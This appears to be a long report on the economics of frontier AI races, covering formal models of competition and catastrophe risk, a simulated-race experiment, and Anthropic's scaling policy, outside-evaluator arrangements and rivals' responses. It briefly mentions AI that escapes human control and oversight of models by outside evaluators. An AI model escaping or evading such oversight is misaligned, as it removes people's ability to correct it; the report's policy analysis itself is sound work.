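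The cancellation depends on catastrophe being equally likely whoever wins. In the first example, if the rival were a careful public project with only a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, losing to it would cost the firm $10 billion. That is better than winning, so the firm would no longer have a reason to race. This may help explain why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can sometimes make society better off. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. The school says Switzerland is pursuing a similar model.

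A public project would have this effect only if it had a real chance of winning. If nobody expected it to finish first, private firms would still race one another. It would also need researchers and computing power, and taking them from the safety teams of private developers would undo some of the benefit. A private laboratory with the same priorities could in principle have the same effect, but its investors would eventually want a return.

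The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When there are few firms, it also makes disaster less likely, because firms spend part of the resources on safety. Beyond the critical number of firms, it makes disaster more likely. The tenfold increase in computing power that SSI plans could therefore be good or bad for safety, even if SSI used it as its rivals would. Whether the industry is past the critical number depends on things nobody has measured, such as how much a given amount of spending improves safety.

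### How much faster a third or fourth laboratory makes the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure to hurry. It models several laboratories during a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's future earnings. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory wins a large commercial prize, and finishing early improves its odds.

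A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if the danger avoided is at least

Nr + k(N − 1)P ÷ (P + NB)

Gan calls this the hurdle. Some of its letters had other meanings in the accounting of spillovers, so here they are afresh:

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a laboratory values income that arrives a month later.
- P is the value of the prize.
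- B is what each surviving laboratory is worth without the prize.
- k measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

The formula compares what a laboratory gains by finishing a month earlier with the danger this adds. The laboratory gains r because its income arrives sooner, and k × (N − 1)/N × P/(P + NB) because its odds of winning improve. Here (N − 1)/N is the chance that a rival would otherwise have won, and P/(P + NB) is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to earn. But a laboratory that slows down alone removes only one Nth of the total danger that all of them would remove by slowing down together. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for a single laboratory only when that total reaches the hurdle, which is N times its private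 gain.

A common rule that slowed every laboratory equally would have a much lower hurdle of just r, because each laboratory's odds of winning would stay the same and together they would count all the danger they avoided. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent a month and P at three times B.

| | Hurdle from discounting (Nr) | Hurdle from the prize | Total hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
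|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The hurdle is measured in total danger over the whole takeoff, not in percentage points of probability. When three laboratories race, none would accept a month's delay by all of them unless it cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73 per cent. Under a common rule, a cut to 74.9 per cent would be enough.

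These figures are inputs and results of a scenario, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan took the three companies, the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that three racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose k to produce that result. The row for three racing laboratories is therefore an assumption, and only the differences between it and the other rows come from the model.

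Gan's scenario also assumes a high chance of catastrophe at full speed, 75 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent, the hurdle for three laboratories is only 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule would cut the chance to about 4 per cent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no value of k reproduces the race he assumes, because waiting a month would avoid so little danger that laboratories would go faster than he assumed even without a prize. His numbers for the effect of a third or fourth laboratory are therefore unsuitable for readers who think AI is fairly safe.

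The row for four laboratories also leaves no computing power for customers, since 95 per cent goes to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. This doesn't hurt the laboratories financially in Gan's model, which leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff. A real company would run out of money, so the rise from 75 to 81 per cent may be a poor guide to the effect of a fourth competitor.

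### Whether a newcomer brings its own danger

The main version of Gan's model keeps the total danger the same when laboratories are added, as long as they all work at the same speed. This isolates the effect of competition, but it is an odd way to model entry, since a fourth laboratory would build a fourth dangerous system. In another version, each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. A laboratory's share of the danger then no longer shrinks as others join, and the prize shrinks relative to the laboratories' combined value. With Gan's parameter values, the hurdle in this version peaks at 8.3 per cent with three laboratories and falls to about 8.0 per cent with four.

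A fourth laboratory could lead the other three to spend slightly less on capability research. The total danger still rises with each added laboratory in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there is one more place where things can go wrong. He warns that this is a numerical result and may not hold for other values.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that only the most advanced system is dangerous. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, and it grows with that gap. A firm that is behind adds no danger of its own until it catches up with the leader.

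The firms in this race can slow down without government intervention. If the danger is low, the only stable outcome is that both race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and in between, either outcome is possible. Under restraint, a firm that is behind goes as fast as it can, while the leader advances to a chosen distance ahead of safety and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both firms pause unless they are too far ahead of safety, in which case they race.

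In this model, greater danger deters firms because a leader who pauses reduces the danger. It had no effect in the example where catastrophe cancelled out, because the rival would have built an equally dangerous system anyway. The case for limiting entry therefore depends heavily on how close behind the leader the next firm is, since a newcomer that closes the gap may take away the leader's chance to wait.

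In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also study two competing firms that cannot restart AI development once they stop. If each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a firm with no competitor would, but no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance again. Delays in finding out what a rival is doing can remove this upper limit.

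Rivalry can also make developers wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release a new system now or test it first. Releasing early wins more customers, so both may rush. But if their technologies are similar, each can learn whether its own system is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. When laboratory testing reveals little, both may wait for the other to release first, even though they would earn more in total if both released at once.

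The race to release is more likely when the first company to release gets a large advantage and when the two companies' technologies are alike, so a newcomer that builds AI in an unusual way may add less to the rush than one that copies the leaders. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw a system that proves unsafe and so prevent further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for an AI that has escaped human control.

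### What happens when one laboratory holds back

Founders of safety-first laboratories often hope that their lab's restraint will influence other developers. A model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offers some support for this, according to UChicago Harris. In the model, if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

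Gan finds a much smaller effect. When one of his three laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is a large improvement for one laboratory to make, but only 27 per cent of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three.

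If one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals may even speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of laboratories and B is what each is worth without the prize. If the laboratories are evenly matched, the prize must be worth more than 3 times B when there are three of them and more than 8 times B when there are four. A cautious newcomer is therefore less able to count on others slowing down when there are more laboratories in the race. This comparison also starts with a company that is already racing and then slows down. Even a cautious company adds some danger by entering, and it has to offset that danger through its effect on the others.

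The same model gives a better result for safety research, which keeps most of its benefit even though laboratories respond by racing faster. Suppose a discovery makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. If laboratories did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In Gan's model, they raise capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the range of improvements he tries, this risk compensation removes 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

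### If every laboratory published everything

Laboratories race partly because they can keep their findings secret. Gan considers what would happen if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, so that all of them worked from the same knowledge. None could get ahead, so none could improve its odds of winning the prize by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also speed up everyone else's, so it would have to consider all the danger it created instead of one Nth of it. The hurdle would fall to r, the same as under a common rule, and capability research would fall to 0.06 per cent of computing power. If the prize were removed but laboratories kept their secrets, capability research would use 0.33 per cent.

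Free copying usually does harm by discouraging research. When the research is dangerous to everyone, that can be an advantage.

Gan names three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. First, a company that publishes late keeps a head start. Epoch AI found closed models to be four months ahead, and with Gan's value of k, that lead would still improve the leader's odds against a follower by about a third. Second, companies can keep some of their research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Third, published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the model does not include.

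A new company can't bring about this result by itself. If only one laboratory publishes its capability findings, the others can use them and still compete for the prize with their own secrets. DeepSeek's publication of GRPO saved other developers work, but it gave them no reason to slow down. A newcomer that publishes everything would therefore add to the knowledge that others use (K) and might well add to R too. Publishing safety findings, by contrast, makes each developer's work less dangerous without helping anyone to win.

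### When competition rewards safety

In the race models, the main harm from an accident falls on everyone. Many failures are more limited, and the company that sells the product pays for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies these smaller failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper, several competing firms build products on one provider's model. Both the provider and the firms can pay for additional safety training, but only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

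Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. For example, two firms might sell partly interchangeable products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and have costs equal to half the highest price any customer would pay. If one firm prevents enough accidents to cut its costs by a fifth, Tsoy's formula implies that its profit rises by about 60 per cent, before it pays for the safety training, and its rival's profit falls by about 13 per cent. The first firm has a strong reason to pay for the training, partly because doing so takes business from its rival, and the rival has the same reason to respond with training of its own.

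A model provider's safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little in safety. More competition among firms that build on a model can make their products safer while the model itself remains less safe than it should be.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result does not contradict the race models. It supports Trout's view that competition encourages the kinds of safety that customers notice.

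### How people behaved in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of these ideas on 338 people recruited online. They paired participants and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also gave them more points immediately, 2 to 2.4 instead of 0.6 to 1. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the race, so nobody knew how long it would last. The player who had gone furthest received 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

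Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. When the maximum was 60 per cent, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Players who were generally more willing to take risks did not choose it significantly more often.

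The results about competition come from later, exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions. Players had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. If both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step that a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to make an unsafe choice again.

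The evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour is therefore better than the evidence that falling behind makes them reckless, despite the paper's title. Even the copying may have other causes, because each choice depended on everything earlier in the game. The experiment also can't show what an additional competitor does, since every race had two players. And players who took risks endangered only their own earnings, whereas most concerns about frontier AI involve harm to other people.

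### Three kinds of newcomer

**A small company far behind the frontier** should have little effect on the race. Suppose a fourth laboratory enters two years behind three evenly matched leaders. Under Gan's formula for the odds of winning, it would win about 5 per cent of the time, and each leader's chance would fall only from 33 to 32 per cent. The leaders would have almost exactly as much to gain from hurrying as before. If the newcomer were only six months behind, its chance would be about 18 per cent. Several developers of open models are roughly that close, so a company that is behind can still affect the race.

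Whether such a company creates additional danger depends on the type of harm. If the main worry is that people lose control of the most capable system, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is sensible and a laggard adds little danger. If the worry is misuse, a year-old, badly protected model may be more useful to an attacker than a newer one with better safeguards. The experiment is weak evidence that companies that are behind will be less cautious. Advocates of limits would therefore have a better case for imposing safety requirements on these companies than for keeping them out.

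**A company that could take the lead** is the kind of newcomer most race models describe, and most of them imply that it makes AI arrive sooner and with more risk. The size of the effect depends on how many rivals it joins. In the United States alone, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are already competing. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, with μ and e equal to 1, a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 80 to 83 per cent, a far smaller increase than the third team causes. In the main version of Gan's model, four laboratories already race as fast as they can, so a fifth adds nothing. With this many competitors, the danger from the newcomer's own systems may matter more than the pressure it puts on others.

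This makes Discovery Loop or SSI somewhat less worrying, with an important exception. A newcomer that suddenly overtook everyone could prevent a pause that the previous leader would otherwise have taken, and established companies might cut their testing to catch up. The best argument for such a newcomer is that it might replace a more dangerous winner. If SSI reached superintelligence first and its system were much less likely than a rival's to cause a catastrophe, this could outweigh the effect of speeding up the race. Until SSI has shown how it makes its systems safe, its stated purpose is only weak evidence that they would be safer.

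**A company that trains no frontier model** does not compete for the prize, so the race models give no direct reason to fear it. If it builds products on another developer's model, Tsoy's results suggest that its competition with similar firms will help reduce ordinary errors. If it sells better safety methods to frontier developers, Gan's results suggest that those developers will offset part of the benefit by going faster, but the public will keep most of it.

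These companies can still affect the race through the money they pay to frontier developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more resources for each firm always bring AGI forward, and also make it more dangerous once too many firms are in the race. One start-up's bill for using a model is too small to matter, but thousands of start-ups together pay for a good deal of frontier research, so a policy that encouraged all of them would need to account for their effect on the race.

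## Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the best-documented example of how a developer founded for safety behaves once it is competing, which models of AI races cannot show. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Five years later it was one of the leading frontier developers and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its record provides some evidence on all four spillovers, though much of that evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

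### What the founders hoped to do

Several of the founders had already helped to speed up AI. At OpenAI in 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size and training data, and they later led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons for starting another frontier laboratory. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well safety methods work as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require working with them.

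In the same statement, Anthropic conceded that this plan creates a "difficult trade-off", because safety research on frontier models could make dangerous technology arrive sooner. Anthropic described some precautions. It generally did not publish its capability research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when public models had nearly caught up. It also planned to promise publicly not to develop models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards.

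The founders also expected to change how their rivals behaved. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and they may have to match a responsible practice if it attracts the best staff. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

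Amodei claims that a company run in this way could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without it. This amounts to claiming that Anthropic's R is negative, meaning that it removes more danger from other companies' systems than it adds. He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Matuschak's published note *Anthropic* found the 2023 statement unpersuasive on two points. The statement did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all face strong pressure to go faster, and it did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The company's later record partly answers both objections.

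### The scaling policy and its imitators

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises. If a model became able to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

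OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) counts both as successes and says they came "within a few months", though Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic also says that some companies have built filters against bioweapons information like the ones it introduced in May 2025.

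Anthropic also says that voluntary policies of this kind informed laws in California, New York and the European Union that require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI agrees that the policies were a foundation for those laws. This contribution to legislation may be the company's most important influence on norms, because the laws also bind developers that would never have copied the policy.

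But Anthropic was only one of several causes. ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, was promoting the same idea in 2023 and advised Anthropic on its policy. Governments were pressing for it too. Britain asked developers for their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic probably made OpenAI and Google DeepMind act sooner, but they would probably have such policies by now even without it.

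The policy also affected Anthropic itself, which says that the need to comply pushed it to build better filters. But the thresholds worked badly. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act with it, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen.

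On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that one company alone may be unable to meet the highest standards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. That may well be true, but a promise to pause matters most when a company can't make its next model safe enough.

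Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If Anthropic's promises encouraged rivals to make their own, those rivals may now follow its retreat.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which outsiders review in some circumstances. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Without outside review, the public would not have learned of this disagreement.

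### The promise to admit outside evaluators

The best evidence that Anthropic influences a rival comes from September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported Amodei's pledge on the 12th. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said "we will do the same". Altman said what he was responding to, whereas outsiders have to infer the influence of the scaling policies from their dates.

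He was less successful at matching the terms. Anthropic began admitting a team from METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four.

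| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
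| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. In the first phase, its agreement with METR covers only one training run, though that run is the largest of its kind so far. Mother Jones and Mowshowitz both conclude that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord gave OpenAI a second reason to act, so Anthropic can't take all the credit even for this programme.

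Anthropic also bargained over its own promise. A Reuters report carried by NDTV says that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

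### Safety research that others used

Anthropic published its Constitutional AI method in December 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, and its judgements then replace many of the human ratings used in RLHF. Two years later, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model described using the constitutional AI approach, with V3's own judgements as the feedback. This is a knowledge spillover (K) from a safety laboratory to a foreign competitor. But DeepSeek credited the method with better results in subjective evaluations, which is a gain in product quality and doesn't show whether the method made V3 less dangerous.

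Anthropic anticipated this objection in a 2023 statement. It argued that if alignment methods also make models more valuable, developers will have a reason to invest in them, and that later safety work builds on the useful methods. The first claim is right, but it also means that developers would have had a reason to invent similar methods themselves.

A second result is closer to what safety funders hope for. In October 2023, Anthropic researchers studied a small language model using sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models that summer. Both companies were direct rivals of Anthropic, and neither could expect the technique to bring in many subscriptions. However, another group had published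 similar results a few weeks before Anthropic did, so the idea would have spread anyway, perhaps more slowly.

Anthropic still holds back its capability findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defends the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap and increase the risks METR is worried about. If so, the secrecy reduces both K and R. But it is weak evidence of self-restraint, because it also protects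 Anthropic's lead, as McCandlish acknowledges when he calls the information commercially sensitive.

### Did Anthropic make its rivals hurry?

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 and made it publicly available only in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reported that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If this is right, Anthropic's work on Claude hurried OpenAI into the race to sell chatbots, even though Anthropic was holding back its own. The effect may have been small, since OpenAI already had the underlying model and could have released it a few months later anyway.

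Anthropic later became a much more serious competitor. It released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Claude Opus 4 followed in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November. Anthropic reported that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August. Customers who switched to Claude presumably preferred it, which counts towards C. But many of them would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, so much of this revenue belongs in B.

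Anthropic's research has also sped up. METR estimates that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. While METR was still collecting this evidence, Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

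These figures show that Anthropic is speeding up, but outsiders can only guess how much its rivals speed up in response. OpenAI would have faced competition from Google, Meta and xAI even without Anthropic. Rivals also put pressure on Anthropic, which blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause. Matuschak's worry about incentives looks well founded on this point.

The main evidence on the other side is that a leading company can call for restraint and be taken seriously. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, although Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. A company gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until it slows down itself. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that it sometimes has, but that at other times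 it has put its business first.

A better test would use rivals' internal records. If a company cut a model's safety testing from eight weeks to four because Anthropic had announced a launch, the added danger would belong in Anthropic's R. Companies publish their safety policies and pledges, but decisions like this rarely become public, so the available record probably makes Anthropic's influence look better than it was.

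### What would have happened without it

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that this is a bad bargain because the standards it calls the top are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in first place. Amodei replies in effect that many companies can now build powerful AI, so how they build it matters enormously, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

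Some invented numbers show how a small change in rivals' behaviour could determine whether Anthropic's entry reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that without Anthropic, one of two rivals would build the first superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anthropic enters and has a one in three chance of finishing first, in which case the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. Its presence makes the rivals hurry, which raises their figure to 12 per cent. The overall risk is then two thirds of 12 plus one third of 6, which is still 10 per cent. If Anthropic's example improves the rivals' safeguards enough to bring their figure down to 11 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9.3 per cent. If they hurry a little more and their figure reaches 13 per cent, the overall risk rises to 10.7 per cent. Amodei and Mowshowitz could therefore agree about everything Anthropic has done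 and still disagree about whether its entry reduced the risk, because their estimates of its effect on rivals differ slightly.

They also have to imagine what the founders would have done otherwise. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would have kept improving its models, so much of their capability work would have happened anyway. They might also have delayed some releases, though Jan Leike's experience suggests that this would have been difficult. Leike joined OpenAI just after they left and led its alignment work. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic. The founders would have been a larger and more senior group, so they might have done better. But Anthropic gave Leike somewhere else to go, and if it attracts the most safety-minded people from other laboratories, those laboratories may become less careful.

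If another company had taken Anthropic's place, rivals would have felt much the same competitive pressure, but Anthropic's safety policies would not have existed. Such a replacement is plausible for the period after ChatGPT, when investors were eager to fund new laboratories. It is less plausible for 2021, when OpenAI and DeepMind were the main contenders and few others were trying to join them. In the simplest race models, a third serious competitor adds much more risk than a sixth, so any harm from Anthropic's entry was probably greatest in its early years, before it had published a scaling policy.

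If no one had set an example, governments and METR would still have pushed companies towards scaling policies. The agreements with outside evaluators are harder to explain without Anthropic. OpenAI might have admitted some evaluators under the White House Accord, but before the accord Altman had already made a much stronger promise in response to Amodei.

### A quieter approach

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) chose almost the opposite course. Its founders said a single goal would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. By mid-2026, SSI had released few publications and no product, so it had taken almost no business from rivals, given users almost nothing and added little to K.

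Secrecy keeps SSI from sharing capability findings with its rivals, but it also prevents the kind of influence Amodei describes. Other companies can't copy a safeguard they have never seen, and recruits can't tell them about it. Rivals may also still feel threatened by a company that stays quiet. Rumours about Anthropic reached OpenAI before Anthropic had a product on the market, and every developer knows that SSI has billions of dollars to spend.

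Anthropic and SSI may also be converging. Anthropic gave up its early restraint about releasing Claude after about a year. SSI's planned tenfold increase in computing power may lead it to release a model too, because a company with such large costs has to keep persuading investors, and a working model is the most obvious way to do that.

### What the next entrant can learn from it

Anthropic shows that a company founded for safety can reach the frontier and that its rivals will copy some of what it does in public. It also shows how long a burdensome promise can last in a competitive market. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after 29 months, before having to pause.

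Frontier developers in California, New York and the European Union are now legally required to publish the kind of plan that Anthropic once wrote voluntarily, so a new safety laboratory would gain little by writing one. It would also start well behind the leading developers, and Amodei says that a company has less influence over rivals when it is not in the lead. To have an effect on norms similar to Anthropic's, it would need to adopt a practice that no leading developer follows yet and that outsiders could check.

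Anthropic is also an unusual case because it succeeded. People study its policies because it became large enough for rivals to notice. A safety laboratory that ran out of money before reaching the frontier would have had little chance to set standards, but it would also have added little danger. A laboratory that reached the frontier but dropped its safety work on the way would have had the worst effects. An investor reading the founders' first statement of their aims could not have told that laboratory apart from Anthropic.

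## What buyers, rivals and regulators cannot see

Customers are no better than investors at telling a careful developer from a careless one. A business can see within a day whether a new AI agent handles its invoices correctly, but not whether the agent will later leak them. Without the record of an established supplier, a new one can offer customers little more than promises. This is an example of what economists call information frictions, which are costs or distortions that arise because one party can't see what another knows. These frictions affect which companies enter the market and how much good or harm those companies do to others.

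### Why safe products can disappear

Suppose a safe product costs 12 to supply and is worth 15 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 8 and is worth 9. Buyers can't tell them apart, but think 40 per cent are safe, so they will pay at most 11.4 (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 9), the average value of a product to them. Sellers of safe products would lose at least 0.6 on every sale, so they leave the market. Once buyers notice that only unsafe products remain, the price falls to 9 or less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars.

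Safe sellers stay in the market only if they can charge 12, which buyers will pay only if they think at least half of the products are safe. Buyers who think 80 per cent of established suppliers' products are safe will pay 13.8 for one, but only 11.4 for an identical product from a newcomer. A careful newcomer therefore stays out and its users lose the benefit (C), while a careless one can enter and make money.

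A careless newcomer also hurts the careful ones. Suppose ten new companies sell one product each, five safe and five unsafe, and buyers know the proportions but not which products are safe. Buyers pay 12, and the safe sellers just break even. If an eleventh company enters with an unsafe product, the price falls to 11.7 and all five safe sellers leave, so its entry adds 1 of value but destroys 15.

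A certificate that buyers trust would let a safe seller charge 15. That leaves 3 after production costs, so the seller will return if the certificate costs less than 3. The limit is lower if competition pushes the price of unsafe products down to 8. A buyer then gains 1 from an unsafe product and will pay only 14 for a safe one, so the certificate has to cost less than 2.

Unsafe sellers will also try to get certified. When unsafe products sell at 9, an unsafe seller makes 1 without a certificate and 7 with one. If applying costs 2, it will apply whenever its chance of passing is better than one in three. If a government cuts the fee to 0.5, it will apply whenever that chance is better than one in 12. Cheap certificates therefore need more accurate tests, or a rule that makes failures public.

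Even a perfect certificate addresses only harm that buyers care about. If the danger falls entirely on outsiders, a safer product is worth no more to a buyer than a riskier one, and the buyer will choose the cheaper of the two even when a label shows which is safer. Certification can therefore support the kinds of safety that Trout expects competition to encourage, but it does little about rare catastrophes unless the law or an insurer requires it.

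### Who tests AI products in 2026

METR, Apollo Research, Irregular, Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes mostly test models at or near the frontier. They report their findings but don't give buyers a pass or fail grade.

A small company will probably struggle to get the same attention. Evaluators have small teams, so they have to choose which models to test, and they have the most reason to test the most capable ones. The cost of a thorough evaluation also depends more on the model than on the number of customers. Suppose it costs $3 million, and the figures in the example above are dollars per customer. A company with ten million customers would pay 30 cents per customer, while one with half a million would pay $6, twice the $3 it has to spare.

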